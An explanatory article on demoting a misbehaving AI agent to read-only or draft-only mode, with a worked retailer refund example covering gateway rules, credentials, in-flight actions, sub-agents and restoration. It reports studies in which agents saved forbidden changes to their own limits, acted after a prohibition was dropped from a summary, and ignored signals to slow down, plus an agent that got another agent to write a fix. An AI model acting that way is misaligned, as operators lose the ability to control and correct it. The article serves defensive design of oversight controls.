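# Demoting an AI agent to read-only or draft-only mode instead of shutting it down

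## What changes when an agent is demoted instead of switched off?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. When an agent misbehaves, the company that runs it can switch it off or take the smaller step of demoting it. A demotion removes only the agent's power to change things, so it can still look things up, answer questions and perhaps draft actions for a person to approve.

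Demotion is possible because the model does not run the tools itself. It produces text, some of which is a request to call a tool with certain inputs. Separate software, usually called the host, checks whether the agent may make the request, then runs the tool or refuses. *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) describes host software built around this separation between what the model proposes and what the host authorises. The host's rules are the agent's permissions, and an operator can change them without retraining the model. Permissions also determine how much damage the agent could do, as six cyber security agencies from five countries stress in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

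The permissions that matter most here are those for read tools, which are meant only to return information, and write tools, which change records, send messages or move money.

Suppose a retailer's support agent handles 1,000 requests an hour (the figures are invented). Of these, 600 need only an answer, such as where a parcel is, and 400 need an action, such as a refund or a new delivery address. The agent has three read tools (search help pages, read order and read customer record) and five write tools (save draft, send email, issue refund, change address and write account note). When a customer reports a broken kettle, the agent reads the order, searches the help pages for the refund policy, issues the refund, emails a confirmation and writes a note on the account. If the agent starts issuing refunds that the policy does not allow, the retailer has to decide how much of the agent to stop.

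### The controls an operator has

A kill switch halts, isolates or disables an agent. TechTarget, a trade publisher, says it should sit outside the model's reasoning loop so the agent cannot override it. The most drastic form, a hard stop, cuts network connections, ends the running software and revokes the agent's keys. One of TechTarget's examples closely resembles the retailer's problem. If a support agent issues refunds outside policy, the switch might disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and halt the current sessions. A kill switch can also cut an agent off from its model, which leaves it unable to act or answer. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike introduced a product that controls access to AI models.

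Some kill switches stop only part of an agent's traffic. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lets operators stop a single request, one conversation, one running copy of an agent or everything belonging to a customer organisation. Within the chosen scope, the agent does nothing. Demotion leaves the agent available to every customer but limits what it can do for each of them.

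A feature flag is a setting that disables one function without new code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes an online retailer that kept flags for many non-critical features in its purchasing flow so it could turn those features off just before a high-demand product launch. Hodgson calls long-lived flags of this sort "kill switches", although the rest of the shop keeps running when they are used. The term has no fixed meaning, so anyone buying or building a kill switch should check how much it stops.

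The same device can be used for agents. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, a page of design advice from Amazon's cloud business, recommends placing flags at the gateway, the checkpoint through which an agent's tool calls pass. AWS considers it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline over one misbehaving feature. It also advises operators to define a fallback for a disabled function, such as keyword search in place of a more sophisticated search, and to tell users when something is unavailable. AWS offers no results from agents that ran with functions turned off.

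A circuit breaker is an automatic cutoff triggered by errors. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes the pattern for programmers as code that wraps a function and counts its failures. After a set number of failures (five in the sample code), the breaker trips, and every later call immediately returns an error without running the function. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* applies the pattern to the services an agent depends on and suggests triggers such as 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row.

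Triggers like these would catch a refund system that had stopped responding, but they would miss the retailer's problem, because a wrongful refund that goes through looks like a success. The retailer would need a trigger based on the refunds themselves, such as their total value per hour.

An operator can use any of these controls to demote an agent. A group of feature flags can remove all the write tools at once, and a circuit breaker can flip those flags without human supervision. However, taking permissions from a running agent requires some care with actions already under way.

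### Four modes

An agent normally runs in full mode, where it uses all its read and write tools without needing approval for each action. Demotion moves a running agent from full mode to one of two reduced modes, draft-only or read-only, and restoration moves it back. In draft-only mode, the agent prepares messages or actions, and a person decides whether to carry them out. In read-only mode, the agent can look things up and answer, but it has no write tools and no queue of proposed actions. A full stop switches the agent off, so it neither acts nor answers.

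For the retailer's agent, the modes work out as follows.

| Tool | Full mode | Draft-only mode | Read-only mode | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read customer record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Save draft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Send email | Yes | Agent drafts, a person sends | No | No |
| Issue refund | Yes | Agent proposes, a person decides | No | No |
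| Change address | Yes | Agent proposes, a person decides | No | No |
| Write account note | Yes | Agent proposes, a person decides | No | No |
| Reply in the chat (not a tool) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the retailer shuts the agent down, all 1,000 requests an hour go to human staff or go unanswered. In read-only mode, the agent can still help the 600 customers who need only an answer. It can explain the refund policy to the other 400 but can't issue their refunds. In draft-only mode, it answers the same 600 and sends staff up to 400 proposed refunds an hour to review, so the number of customers who get refunds depends on how many reviewers the retailer can find. This assumes the agent's answers are still sound, but an agent that has just misread the refund policy may well misstate it too.

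The retailer could also turn off only the refund tool and leave the other seven on. This is not a demotion as defined here, because the agent would still send emails and change addresses unsupervised. It is suitable when the retailer can trace the fault to one tool. If nobody yet knows why the agent issued the refunds, there is little reason to trust it to change addresses.

Other designs divide up the ground differently. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework developed largely at the bank Barclays, set out four levels of containment:

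1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but cannot make new plans until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses certain tools and receives read-only versions where these exist.
4. The agent moves to a simulated environment, where tools return realistic responses and nothing real happens.

Demotion to read-only mode corresponds to the third of the framework's four levels. Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that the four levels fail to contain because, they argue, an abrupt stop also does damage. A trading agent that is stopped halfway through a series of trades, for example, may leave the bank exposed to losses. They tested the framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, using activity logs that a language model had written. The test measured how well the framework detected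 and blocked violations but not whether agents completed their tasks, so it provides no evidence on how useful an agent remains without its write tools.

Similar controls exist in products that companies use today. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes those in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work made by Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. One switch disables the agent's connections to other systems for every user in an organisation, including those in the middle of a session. Narrower controls remove access for particular groups, or turn off only the write operations on a single connection. Clinton advises companies to map out all of these layers before an incident.

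### Two unclear boundaries

The table is simpler than the systems it describes. Saving a draft is itself a write, since it adds something to the mailbox, and permissions do not always separate drafting from sending. Google describes one Gmail permission as "Manage drafts and send emails." Nylas' *Google OAuth scopes*, a guide from a company that sells email integrations, lists this permission as required for writing drafts and sufficient for sending.

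So if the retailer's agent saves its drafts in Gmail under this permission, the agent's credential can also send email. The host then keeps the agent in draft-only mode by giving it no tool for sending. This may be good enough. Clinton recommends drafts without automatic sending as the default for an email agent that also reads web search results, and argues that an agent never attempts an action missing from its tool list. He warns, however, that agents that control a browser or a command line can reach the same action by another route. The retailer could also keep drafts in its own queue, outside the mailbox, and give the agent read-only access to Gmail.

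The other difficulty is that an agent can do harm through its answers alone. An email reply can wait as a draft until someone approves it, but a live chat reply reaches the customer as soon as the agent produces it. For example, a read-only agent can't issue a refund, but it can tell a customer "your refund is approved", and the customer will then expect the money. The table assumes that chat replies go straight to the customer in both reduced modes. A stricter retailer could hold every reply for approval in draft-only mode, but its staff would then have up to 1,000 items an hour to read instead of 400, and customers would no longer get live replies.

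An agent's messages can also lead to changes that it has no tool to make. Clinton reports a case at Anthropic involving an agent that helps staff respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it could not edit code. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent then found the cause of the fault and, before any person was present, asked a second agent over Slack to write the fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. Nobody had demoted this agent, and the outcome was good. But to know what a demoted agent can still bring about, an operator has to consider which people and agents act on its messages, as well as which tools it has.

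### Demotion is not a cautious launch in reverse

Much of the advice about read-only agents concerns new ones. *The Read-Only Ratchet* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, proposes that an agent start with read access only, then suggest actions, and gain more permissions as evidence of good behaviour builds up. These stages closely resemble the read-only and draft-only modes used in demotion, and a company that has launched an agent this way has at least seen it work without write tools.

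A demoted agent is in a different position from a new read-only agent, though. The new agent has instructions written for the tools it has, and no customer relies on it for refunds yet. A demoted agent may be halfway through a conversation in which it has just promised a refund. It may also have in-flight actions, meaning actions begun but not finished when its permissions change, and 400 customers an hour still arrive wanting something done. At launch the operator has no evidence yet that the agent can handle write tools, but after an incident the operator has evidence that it cannot. The blog post lists zero damage from mistakes as an advantage of the read-only stage. That is too generous even to a new agent if it talks to customers, and it is a poor assumption about an agent that has already gone wrong.

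The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise companies to widen an agent's access in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it further and when to roll back autonomy and access after failures. They also want permissions to tighten automatically when unexpected behaviour appears.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were putting software into reduced modes long before there were agents. This is called graceful degradation. When one part of a system fails, the rest continues to do its most important work. The standard example in AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* is an online shop whose recommendation system has failed. The shop should display the rest of the page instead of an error message. Databases are particularly well suited to this. A relational database normally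 has a single primary copy that accepts changes. When that copy is down, other copies can still answer queries, and new changes can wait in a queue until the primary returns.

The programmers' website Stack Overflow did something similar during a brief outage in January 2017. According to *When Always On Isn't* (2017), the site's software first tried to connect to its database, and showed a page saying the whole site was down if it could not. If it could connect, it checked whether the database would accept changes. If the database would not, the site ran only the queries that read data, and put a banner across the top of each page saying it was in read-only mode. *Seven ways to fortify your application*, a conference talk from the cloud hosting company Heroku, presents the same two options to developers. Maintenance mode stops the application completely, and an operator should be able to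 trigger it with one button. Read-only mode is for an application that can still be useful without making changes.

The agencies borrow the term in their guidance and ask that agents keep partial functionality when some of their functions fail. The comparison fits best when a tool is at fault. If the refund system is broken, the retailer can disable it, leaving the agent in much the same position as Stack Overflow, with one part down and the others working.

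The comparison with a read-only database fits less well when the agent has misbehaved. Stack Overflow's database could not accept changes, but nobody had reason to doubt the pages it served. In the retailer's case, the refund tool works but the model that called it is suspect, and in read-only mode that model still writes every answer. A database can also apply its waiting changes as soon as it recovers, because users asked for them and nothing was wrong with the requests. In draft-only mode, the waiting proposals come from the suspect model, so someone has to read each one before it takes effect.

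## How is a running agent demoted, and how does it get its permissions back?

Suppose the retailer moves its support agent into read-only mode at 2 p.m., while customers are in the middle of conversations. The agent has to lose its five write tools and keep its three read tools. The retailer can do this in five steps:

1. Change the rules that determine which tool calls go through.
2. Narrow or revoke the credentials behind the write tools.
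3. Take the write tools off the list that the model receives.
4. Tell the model and the customers what has changed.
5. Attempt a harmless write and confirm that it fails.

The rule change comes first because it is quick and prevents most of the damage. The later steps deal with what it misses.

### Blocking the write tools

AWS sells a ready-made version of the first step, a gateway that checks each tool call against rules the customer has written. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), these rules sit outside the agent's code, so security staff can change them without modifying it.

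A call goes through only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule that forbids only a refund tool and an emergency rule that forbids every tool. Neither would make the retailer's agent read-only. The first would leave four write tools on, and the second would also block the read tools, so the agent could chat but couldn't look up a parcel. The retailer could forbid its five write tools by name, but forbidding everything except the three read tools would be safer because it would also block any newly added write tool.

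AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* describes a refund agent whose operator writes an emergency rule in advance and turns it on when needed. The example also shows two ways a demotion can fail unnoticed. First, the service has a log-only mode that records its decisions but lets every call through, so an operator who tests rules in this mode has to remember to switch to enforcement. Second, a forbidding rule blocks nothing if it gets the tool's name wrong. The rules in AWS's example refer to the refund tool with the prefix "RefundTarget", but the gateway in the same example registers it under "RefundTool". AWS checks new rules automatically and may catch such a mistake.

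Speed is less of a problem. AWS says rule changes at the gateway spread quickly, and changes to settings inside the agent's software can take effect within seconds if the software checks for updates often enough. The retailer's agent handles 400 requests for action an hour, or one every nine seconds, so a ten-second delay would let through about one more request.

### Credentials and the tool list

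A gateway rule applies only to calls that pass through the gateway. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the rules cover only tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. If the retailer's agent also has its own Gmail credential and can run code that uses it, the gateway won't stop the agent from sending email.

The retailer therefore needs to change the credentials as well. Revoking them often removes too much access, because the same credential may serve both the tool that reads an order and the tool that refunds it. The retailer then has to replace it with a read-only one. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out approved requests for the agent, which avoids much of this work. They also warn that a credential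 can omit a restriction that was in the rule. In their example, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general, so the mail service accepts messages to anyone.

The next step is to update the model's list of tools. AWS's gateway does this automatically, leaving out any tool that the rules would never let the agent call. A listed tool can still fail when the agent calls it, because some rules depend on the inputs. For example, a rule might permit refunds under $500 and block larger ones. In conversations that began before 2 p.m., the model may still have the old list in its context and keep requesting refunds. The retailer therefore relies on the check on each call for protection, while the shorter list mainly reduces pointless attempts.

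### Telling the model and the customers

If nobody tells the model about the demotion, it has to work out what happened from error messages. When AWS's gateway blocks a call, the error includes the words "not allowed due to policy enforcement". A support agent that applies a refund policy could easily misread this and tell a customer that the policy doesn't cover their purchase. Wang and colleagues want a contained agent to receive feedback it can interpret, so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop of confused attempts.

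The retailer should state plainly in the model's instructions that refunds are unavailable because of a technical restriction, that this does not affect whether the customer is owed one, and that the agent should pass the request to a named queue. Customers need the same information, ideally from a fixed banner that the model does not write.

Demoting the agent with only an instruction, such as "do not issue refunds", makes the model less likely to request a refund but leaves the permission in place. The host will still run a refund call if the model makes one.

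*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) tested agents that could edit their own settings, including limits such as which folders they could write to and who could message them. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 test cases. Hossain and Mahmud then tried two prohibitions in the prompt, one naming the forbidden settings and one describing the forbidden effects. Each row below covers 36 cases.

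| How the user phrased the request | No protection | Prompt names the settings | Prompt describes the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the change | 17 forbidden changes | 0 | 19 |
| Described only a goal | 8 forbidden changes | 10 | 0 |

Each prohibition worked only on requests phrased in similar terms. With both in place, 4 forbidden changes still went through in 36 cases. When the researchers enforced the limits in software, the two main models tried to make a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases, but none was saved. The test used only six wordings of each kind and concerned settings rather than refunds, so the exact rates won't apply to the retailer, but it should expect a similar weakness. An instruction not to "issue refunds" might fail when a customer asks the agent to put things right.

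An agent can also lose instructions during a long conversation, because host software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes cases in which the summary kept the agent's goal but dropped a prohibition, and the agent then took the forbidden action. One agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on its next turn. Given the same incomplete summary of a content moderation task, the model Hy4-preview asked for approval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash suspended five accounts.

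Asking an agent to restrain itself is no more dependable. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested signals servers can send to a connected agent. A request to slow down had no measurable effect, and in 100 trials no agent passed a warning on to its operator. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Testing that the demotion worked

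Finally, someone should try to issue a refund through the gateway using the agent's identity. The refund has to be on a dummy order, because it will go through if the demotion has failed. AWS documents a sample call of this kind, a $450 refund for a defective product, and the error that a blocked call returns.

A failed test refund doesn't prove that the demotion worked, because a misspelled tool name or an invalid order number would also produce an error. Hossain and Mahmud advise evaluators to check that a safeguard fired before crediting it with a good result. For the retailer, this means reading the reason for the refusal, repeating the test for all five write tools and checking that the agent can still read an order.

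### Actions already under way

When the agent is demoted at 2 p.m., it has issued the refund to the customer with the broken kettle but has not yet sent the confirmation or written the account note, and the demotion blocks both. The customer gets the money, but the account doesn't show the refund, so a member of staff may issue it again the next day.

Shutting the agent down would leave the same gap, but a demoted agent is still talking to the customer. This can help, because the agent can look up the order and report what happened. But it may also conclude from the blocked note that the refund failed, and tell the customer so.

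The operator's options depend on how far the action has got. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls the point at which a tool call takes effect outside the system the "action commit". The operator can block the call before that point, but afterwards needs a second action to undo the first, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Zhou and Zhang add that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Only the service carrying out the request can cancel it.

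The hardest case is a refund request that timed out, because the refund may have gone through anyway. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the money as possibly spent until the payment service confirms the outcome. The kettle case is simpler because the refund call is known to have succeeded. The host can write the account note itself, without giving the model back any write tools.

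Another weakness of draft-only mode is that it relies on the software to wait for a person's decision before acting. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, a second action in the same step went ahead during the pause. A reviewer at the retailer could reject a refund and find that the email announcing it had already gone out. Khan also found actions that took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

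Khan's basic tests used no language model, so they show that the flaw exists but not how often it matters. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, the flaw appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and did not trigger it. The retailer can avoid the problem by blocking each write tool separately at the gateway instead of relying on the framework to pause. Khan built a similar external checkpoint, which stopped every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per write.

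### Cached authorisations, scheduled jobs and sub-agents

By the time the agent is demoted, some of its power may lie outside it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are not enough. The table applies this analysis to the retailer, using invented examples.

| What the retailer sees | What may still act | Example |
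|---|---|---|
| The system confirms that it cancelled a task | Work that another service has already accepted | A refund waiting in the payment provider's queue |
| The agent's process has ended | Scheduled jobs and remote tasks | A job that emails discount codes at 6 p.m. |
| The agent's credential no longer works | Cached authorisations and other credentials derived from it | A payment service that approved the agent at 1:55 p.m. and doesn't check again for an hour |

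Shutting the agent down leaves most of these behind too, but people are more likely to look for them after a shutdown than when the agent seems to be working normally.

Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the agent's authority and also putting a barrier at the service that would carry out the action. In their small simulation, an action scheduled before the withdrawal still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that only withdrew authority. In the two runs that added a barrier, the receiving service rejected the action. Their method returns the verdict "indeterminate" whenever evidence is missing, so a service that does not reply never counts as stopped. The retailer could likewise list every service the agent can write to and mark each one as closed, open or unknown.

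Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, present a similar problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they can keep running unseen after an operator terminates the agent that launched them. A sub-agent with its own copy of the refund permission could likewise keep issuing refunds unseen after an operator demotes its parent. Wang and colleagues address this by extending a restriction on a parent agent to its sub-agents.

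Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, use software that limits each sub-agent, or child, from the moment it starts:

scope(child) ⊆ grant(child) ∩ scope(parent)

A sub-agent can do only what both its own grant and its parent's permissions allow. Suppose the retailer's policy lets a sub-agent read orders and issue refunds. If a parent in read-only mode starts the sub-agent, it can only read orders. But a sub-agent started at 1:55 p.m., while the parent was still in full mode, received the refund permission and may keep it after the demotion. This is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends rechecking authority at every privileged action, especially after delays and retries.

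Zhan and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring a demotion. In their smart-home testbed, an assistant answered questions and controlled a desk lamp, and the researchers put a corrupted entry into the device schedule it relied on. One of their containment methods removed only the assistant's permission to control devices, so it could still answer users. When the alert came after the assistant had already read the schedule, an uncontained assistant went on to send 13 faulty lamp commands per run. The demoted assistant sent none, and a separate automation agent kept working normally. But nearly all of the roughly 33 answers the demoted assistant gave after the alert still drew on the corrupted data.

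Clearing a queue of pending actions would be a poor substitute for blocking a tool. Zhan and colleagues also tested seven other multi-agent workflows, where containment could still prevent 76 harmful actions when the alert came. The agents had issued only one of those actions by then, so the other 75 were not yet in any queue.

### Two designs that tighten permissions automatically

The retailer's staff demoted the agent by hand. *MI9*, Wang and colleagues' framework, is meant to choose among four levels of containment automatically, based on the seriousness of the violation and a score for how much autonomy the agent has. The third level replaces write tools with read-only versions. In one illustration, which is close to the retailer's case, a support agent begins rewriting refund policies during live chats, and the framework responds with closer monitoring. In another, a retail banking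 agent tries to change system settings, and the framework removes its administrator privileges and makes it read-only. The retailer might well want the stricter response in both cases, since each wrongful refund made during monitoring costs money.

In its test, which used synthetic scenarios and a language model as the scorer, the framework detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts before they were complete. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools blocked 12% and 2%.

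Tallam's architecture has an operation called "Narrow", which lets an agent continue with a strictly smaller set of permissions. In Tallam's example, an agent has picked a tool with broader access than the current step requires, so the system reduces the agent's permissions for that one call. A support agent that needs to refund $30, for instance, might temporarily receive permission to refund only that order.

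Narrow limits one agent during one task, often as a precaution. It is usually briefer than a demotion, which covers every conversation and follows a fault. For both, software must be able to change the agent's permissions mid-task, and the change has to reach every system that enforces them. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the unexpired permissions shared by the whole chain of people and agents that delegated to it. If the system recalculates these on every call, cutting a permission anywhere in the chain also removes it from the sub-agents below.

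The part of the system that Tallam built to make these decisions calculated reduced permissions correctly in every trial, within millionths of a second. Tallam has not tested the whole architecture on a live agent benchmark. There is good reason to think software can reduce permissions quickly and accurately, but neither design comes with evidence about the quality of the remaining service.

### Deciding when to restore the agent

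Blocking the refund tool stops the wrongful refunds immediately, but it doesn't show whether the retailer's agent would issue them again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that learn from experience by updating their own memory or skills. The survey covers 683 papers and finds little evidence on what happens after such agents resume. If the retailer's agent has saved a mistaken version of the refund policy in its memory, read-only mode may leave it there, and the agent could act on it as soon as the refund tool is restored.

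Before restoring any permissions, the retailer should find out why the agent issued the refunds, fix the cause, and settle every in-flight action. The fix should cover anything the agent stored. The retailer then needs evidence that the agent now makes the right decisions, which draft-only mode is a good way to get. Staff can give the agent new cases as well as the ones it got wrong, and compare its proposals with their own decisions. AWS's log-only mode would be a bad choice for this stage because the agent would still issue real refunds.

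The retailer can then restore the tools one at a time. Tallam suggests classifying actions by whether the company can reverse them, and the same classification gives a sensible order for restoring tools. Account notes could return early, since staff can correct them. Emails should come later because nobody can recall them, and refunds last because they cost money. The refund tool can return in stages. AWS's sample rule permits refunds below $500, but the retailer could start at $20 and raise the limit as the agent makes more good decisions. At each stage, the retailer should be able to withdraw the tool immediately.

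### Old drafts and repeated actions

By the time the agent regains access to the refund tool, many of its queued drafts may no longer make sense. Suppose the agent drafted a $40 refund on Monday, the customer phoned on Tuesday and got the refund from a member of staff, and the retailer restored the agent on Wednesday. Approving the draft would pay the customer twice. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of the permissions authorised an action and checking that that version still applies. The retailer should also check each draft against the order's current state and discard any that are too old, rather than let the restored agent work through the backlog.

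Unfinished actions carry a similar risk. Khan found that both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph can restart a step from the beginning when an agent resumes, repeating anything the step did before the pause. An email sent at 1:59 p.m. could go out again after the agent gets its permissions back.

The standard protection is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore a repeat. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested such keys together with a rule that the software must check whether an action has already happened before retrying it. In one simulated task, an agent had to set up a customer account and send exactly one welcome message. When faults were frequent, an ordinary agent repeated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for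 an agent with the protections. On a second task, recording an invoice, the rate fell from 76% to 20%. The comparison somewhat favours the protections, because the ordinary agent was told to retry without checking. In a separate, smaller test, checking and never retrying produced slightly fewer duplicates than checking and then retrying.

Mansoor and colleagues build each key from the agent's identity and the action's type, contents and time period. This works for a retry a few seconds later, but it could fail after a demotion lasting several hours, because the new time period would change the key. Rewording an email would also change it. Zhou and Zhang note that after a timeout, an agent may split a request or switch to another tool, so the repeat no longer carries the original identifier. The retailer should instead base the key on the purpose of the action, such as "refund for the kettle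 on order 12345", and store it with the draft. The payment service will then recognise the refund whenever it arrives, as long as it keeps old keys for long enough.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes tests for demoting an agent and for restoring its permissions. One withdraws an agent's permission to send email while a request is under way, and the system passes only if it allows no email after the withdrawal. Another has an agent retry a payment with the same key after a timeout. A company could run both tests before it needs to demote an agent.

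### How a temporary demotion becomes permanent

A demotion can easily outlast its cause. The retailer's agent still answers 600 requests an hour, so no outage alarm goes off, and staff get used to handling the other 400.

The controls can make the problem harder to see. Under AWS's rules, a forgotten rule that forbids an action overrides any permission someone adds later. A developer who tries to turn refunds back on in six months may find that nothing happens, and the agent's tool list won't help explain why, because the refund tool won't appear on it. AWS recommends monitoring which tools are off and raising an alarm when the agent uses its fallbacks more than normal, but if the demotion lasts long enough, heavy fallback use becomes normal and may no longer trigger the alarm.

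The choice of control also affects how easily an operator can restore permissions. Zhan and colleagues distinguish holds, which an operator can lift, from revocations, which are permanent. A hold on a task or a queued message suits the first few minutes, when nobody knows how serious the fault is. Once a credential is revoked, someone has to issue a new one, which may require approval from people who were not involved in the incident.

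Every demotion should have a named owner and a review date. On that date, the owner should restore the tools, extend the demotion or formally make the agent read-only. The permissions should not return automatically, because the passing of time is no evidence that anyone has fixed the agent.

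## What harm can an agent still do when it can only read and answer?

After a successful demotion, the retailer's agent can still do harm by reading and answering. A tool on the read list may actually change something. An answer may reveal a confidential record, mislead a customer or trigger an action in another system, and too many lookups can overload a database. Read-only mode does little to prevent most of these harms.

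### Read tools that change things

Web engineers have had to define a read precisely, because browsers and search engines send huge numbers of requests that nobody checks. Each request names a method, such as GET, which fetches a page, or POST, which submits data. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the technical standard for these requests, defines a method as "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, which includes GET but not POST. The sender of a safe request neither asks for a change on the server nor expects one. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden on the server.

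The definition covers what the sender asks for, but the server may do more. Most servers log each request, and the log could eventually fill up and crash the server. Following an advertisement is also a safe request, although it often charges the advertiser. The standard doesn't hold the sender accountable for such side effects. The owner of a page must instead make sure that fetching it never performs an unsafe action, such as deleting something because the address contains "page?do=delete". W3C's *Safe interactions*, a 2004 talk from the web's main standards body, likewise calls it wrong to publish a link that charges a credit card when someone follows it.

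Many site owners ignored this rule, which caused problems for some of them in May 2005. Google had just released a test version of Web Accelerator, which made browsing seem faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a blog post by the software company 37signals, says customers reported that their pages were disappearing from Backpack, the company's new organiser. The accelerator was following the links on each page, including those marked "delete", and ignoring the "Are you sure?" message that would have made a person stop.

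Search engines had followed links for years, but they couldn't log in. The accelerator worked through the user's own browser, so it reached links behind a password. An agent with its own credentials can reach such links too.

Google had tried to keep its accelerator from following links that triggered actions. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because Google assumed that a link for deleting something would normally have one. Google conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, admitted that deletions should have used buttons instead of links. 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause.

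The practical rule is to classify tools by their effects rather than their names. The retailer might have a tool called "get return label" that buys postage each time the agent calls it, or one called "check stock" that reserves the item for an hour. Even "read order" could lock the order so that staff can't edit it. One reader of the 37signals post had built systems that locked a record whenever someone opened it intending to change it.

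The retailer can find such effects by calling each tool on a dummy order in a test copy of its systems, then comparing the records before and after. It should also check what outside services have charged. Some tools need more than one test because their effect depends on the input. For instance, a tool that runs any database query can read or delete data, so it belongs on the read list only if its credential does not allow changes.

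An extra line in a log is usually harmless, but a tool that buys postage should be on the write list so that read-only mode removes it. Until someone adds it to that list, the demoted agent can still use it. The retailer runs both the agent and the tools, so it can't pass on the blame as the sender of a web request can to the page's owner.

### Confidential records in answers

Anything the agent can read may end up in one of its answers. Demotion removes the email tool, so the agent can no longer email a customer's details to a stranger, but it could still reveal them to one in chat.

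Google confirmed to Hicks that Web Accelerator had also shown people pages saved under other users' names, on as many as five sites. Marissa Mayer, a Google director, said this looked worse than it was, because the viewers weren't logged in as those users and couldn't do anything in their accounts. Read-only mode offers roughly the same protection. It prevents changes to another person's account but doesn't stop a stranger from reading the page.

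When an agent reveals information it shouldn't, the cause is often a read tool with too much access. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security risks, Dehghantanha (2026) warns that a document search without access controls may return material the user isn't entitled to see. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

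The retailer's "read customer record" tool has the same flaw if it accepts any customer number, because the model can then open any customer's record. The host could take the number from the customer's login, so that the tool can return only that customer's record. The host could also leave out fields the agent doesn't need, such as date of birth. The agencies also recommend data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing data for confidential material, and say it should be adapted to how agents behave.

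If the agent has already shown one customer another's details, the retailer should withdraw the tools that read orders and customer records, leaving only the help pages, instead of putting the agent in read-only mode. The agent could still explain the refund policy, but it couldn't find anyone's parcel. Because a disclosure can't be undone, preventing another is worth losing a good part of the 600 answers an hour that made demotion attractive.

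### Wrong answers

Software with no power to act can still cost people money by giving a wrong answer. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and did not get it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

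The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada made it negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct policy didn't help Air Canada, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages,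 the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

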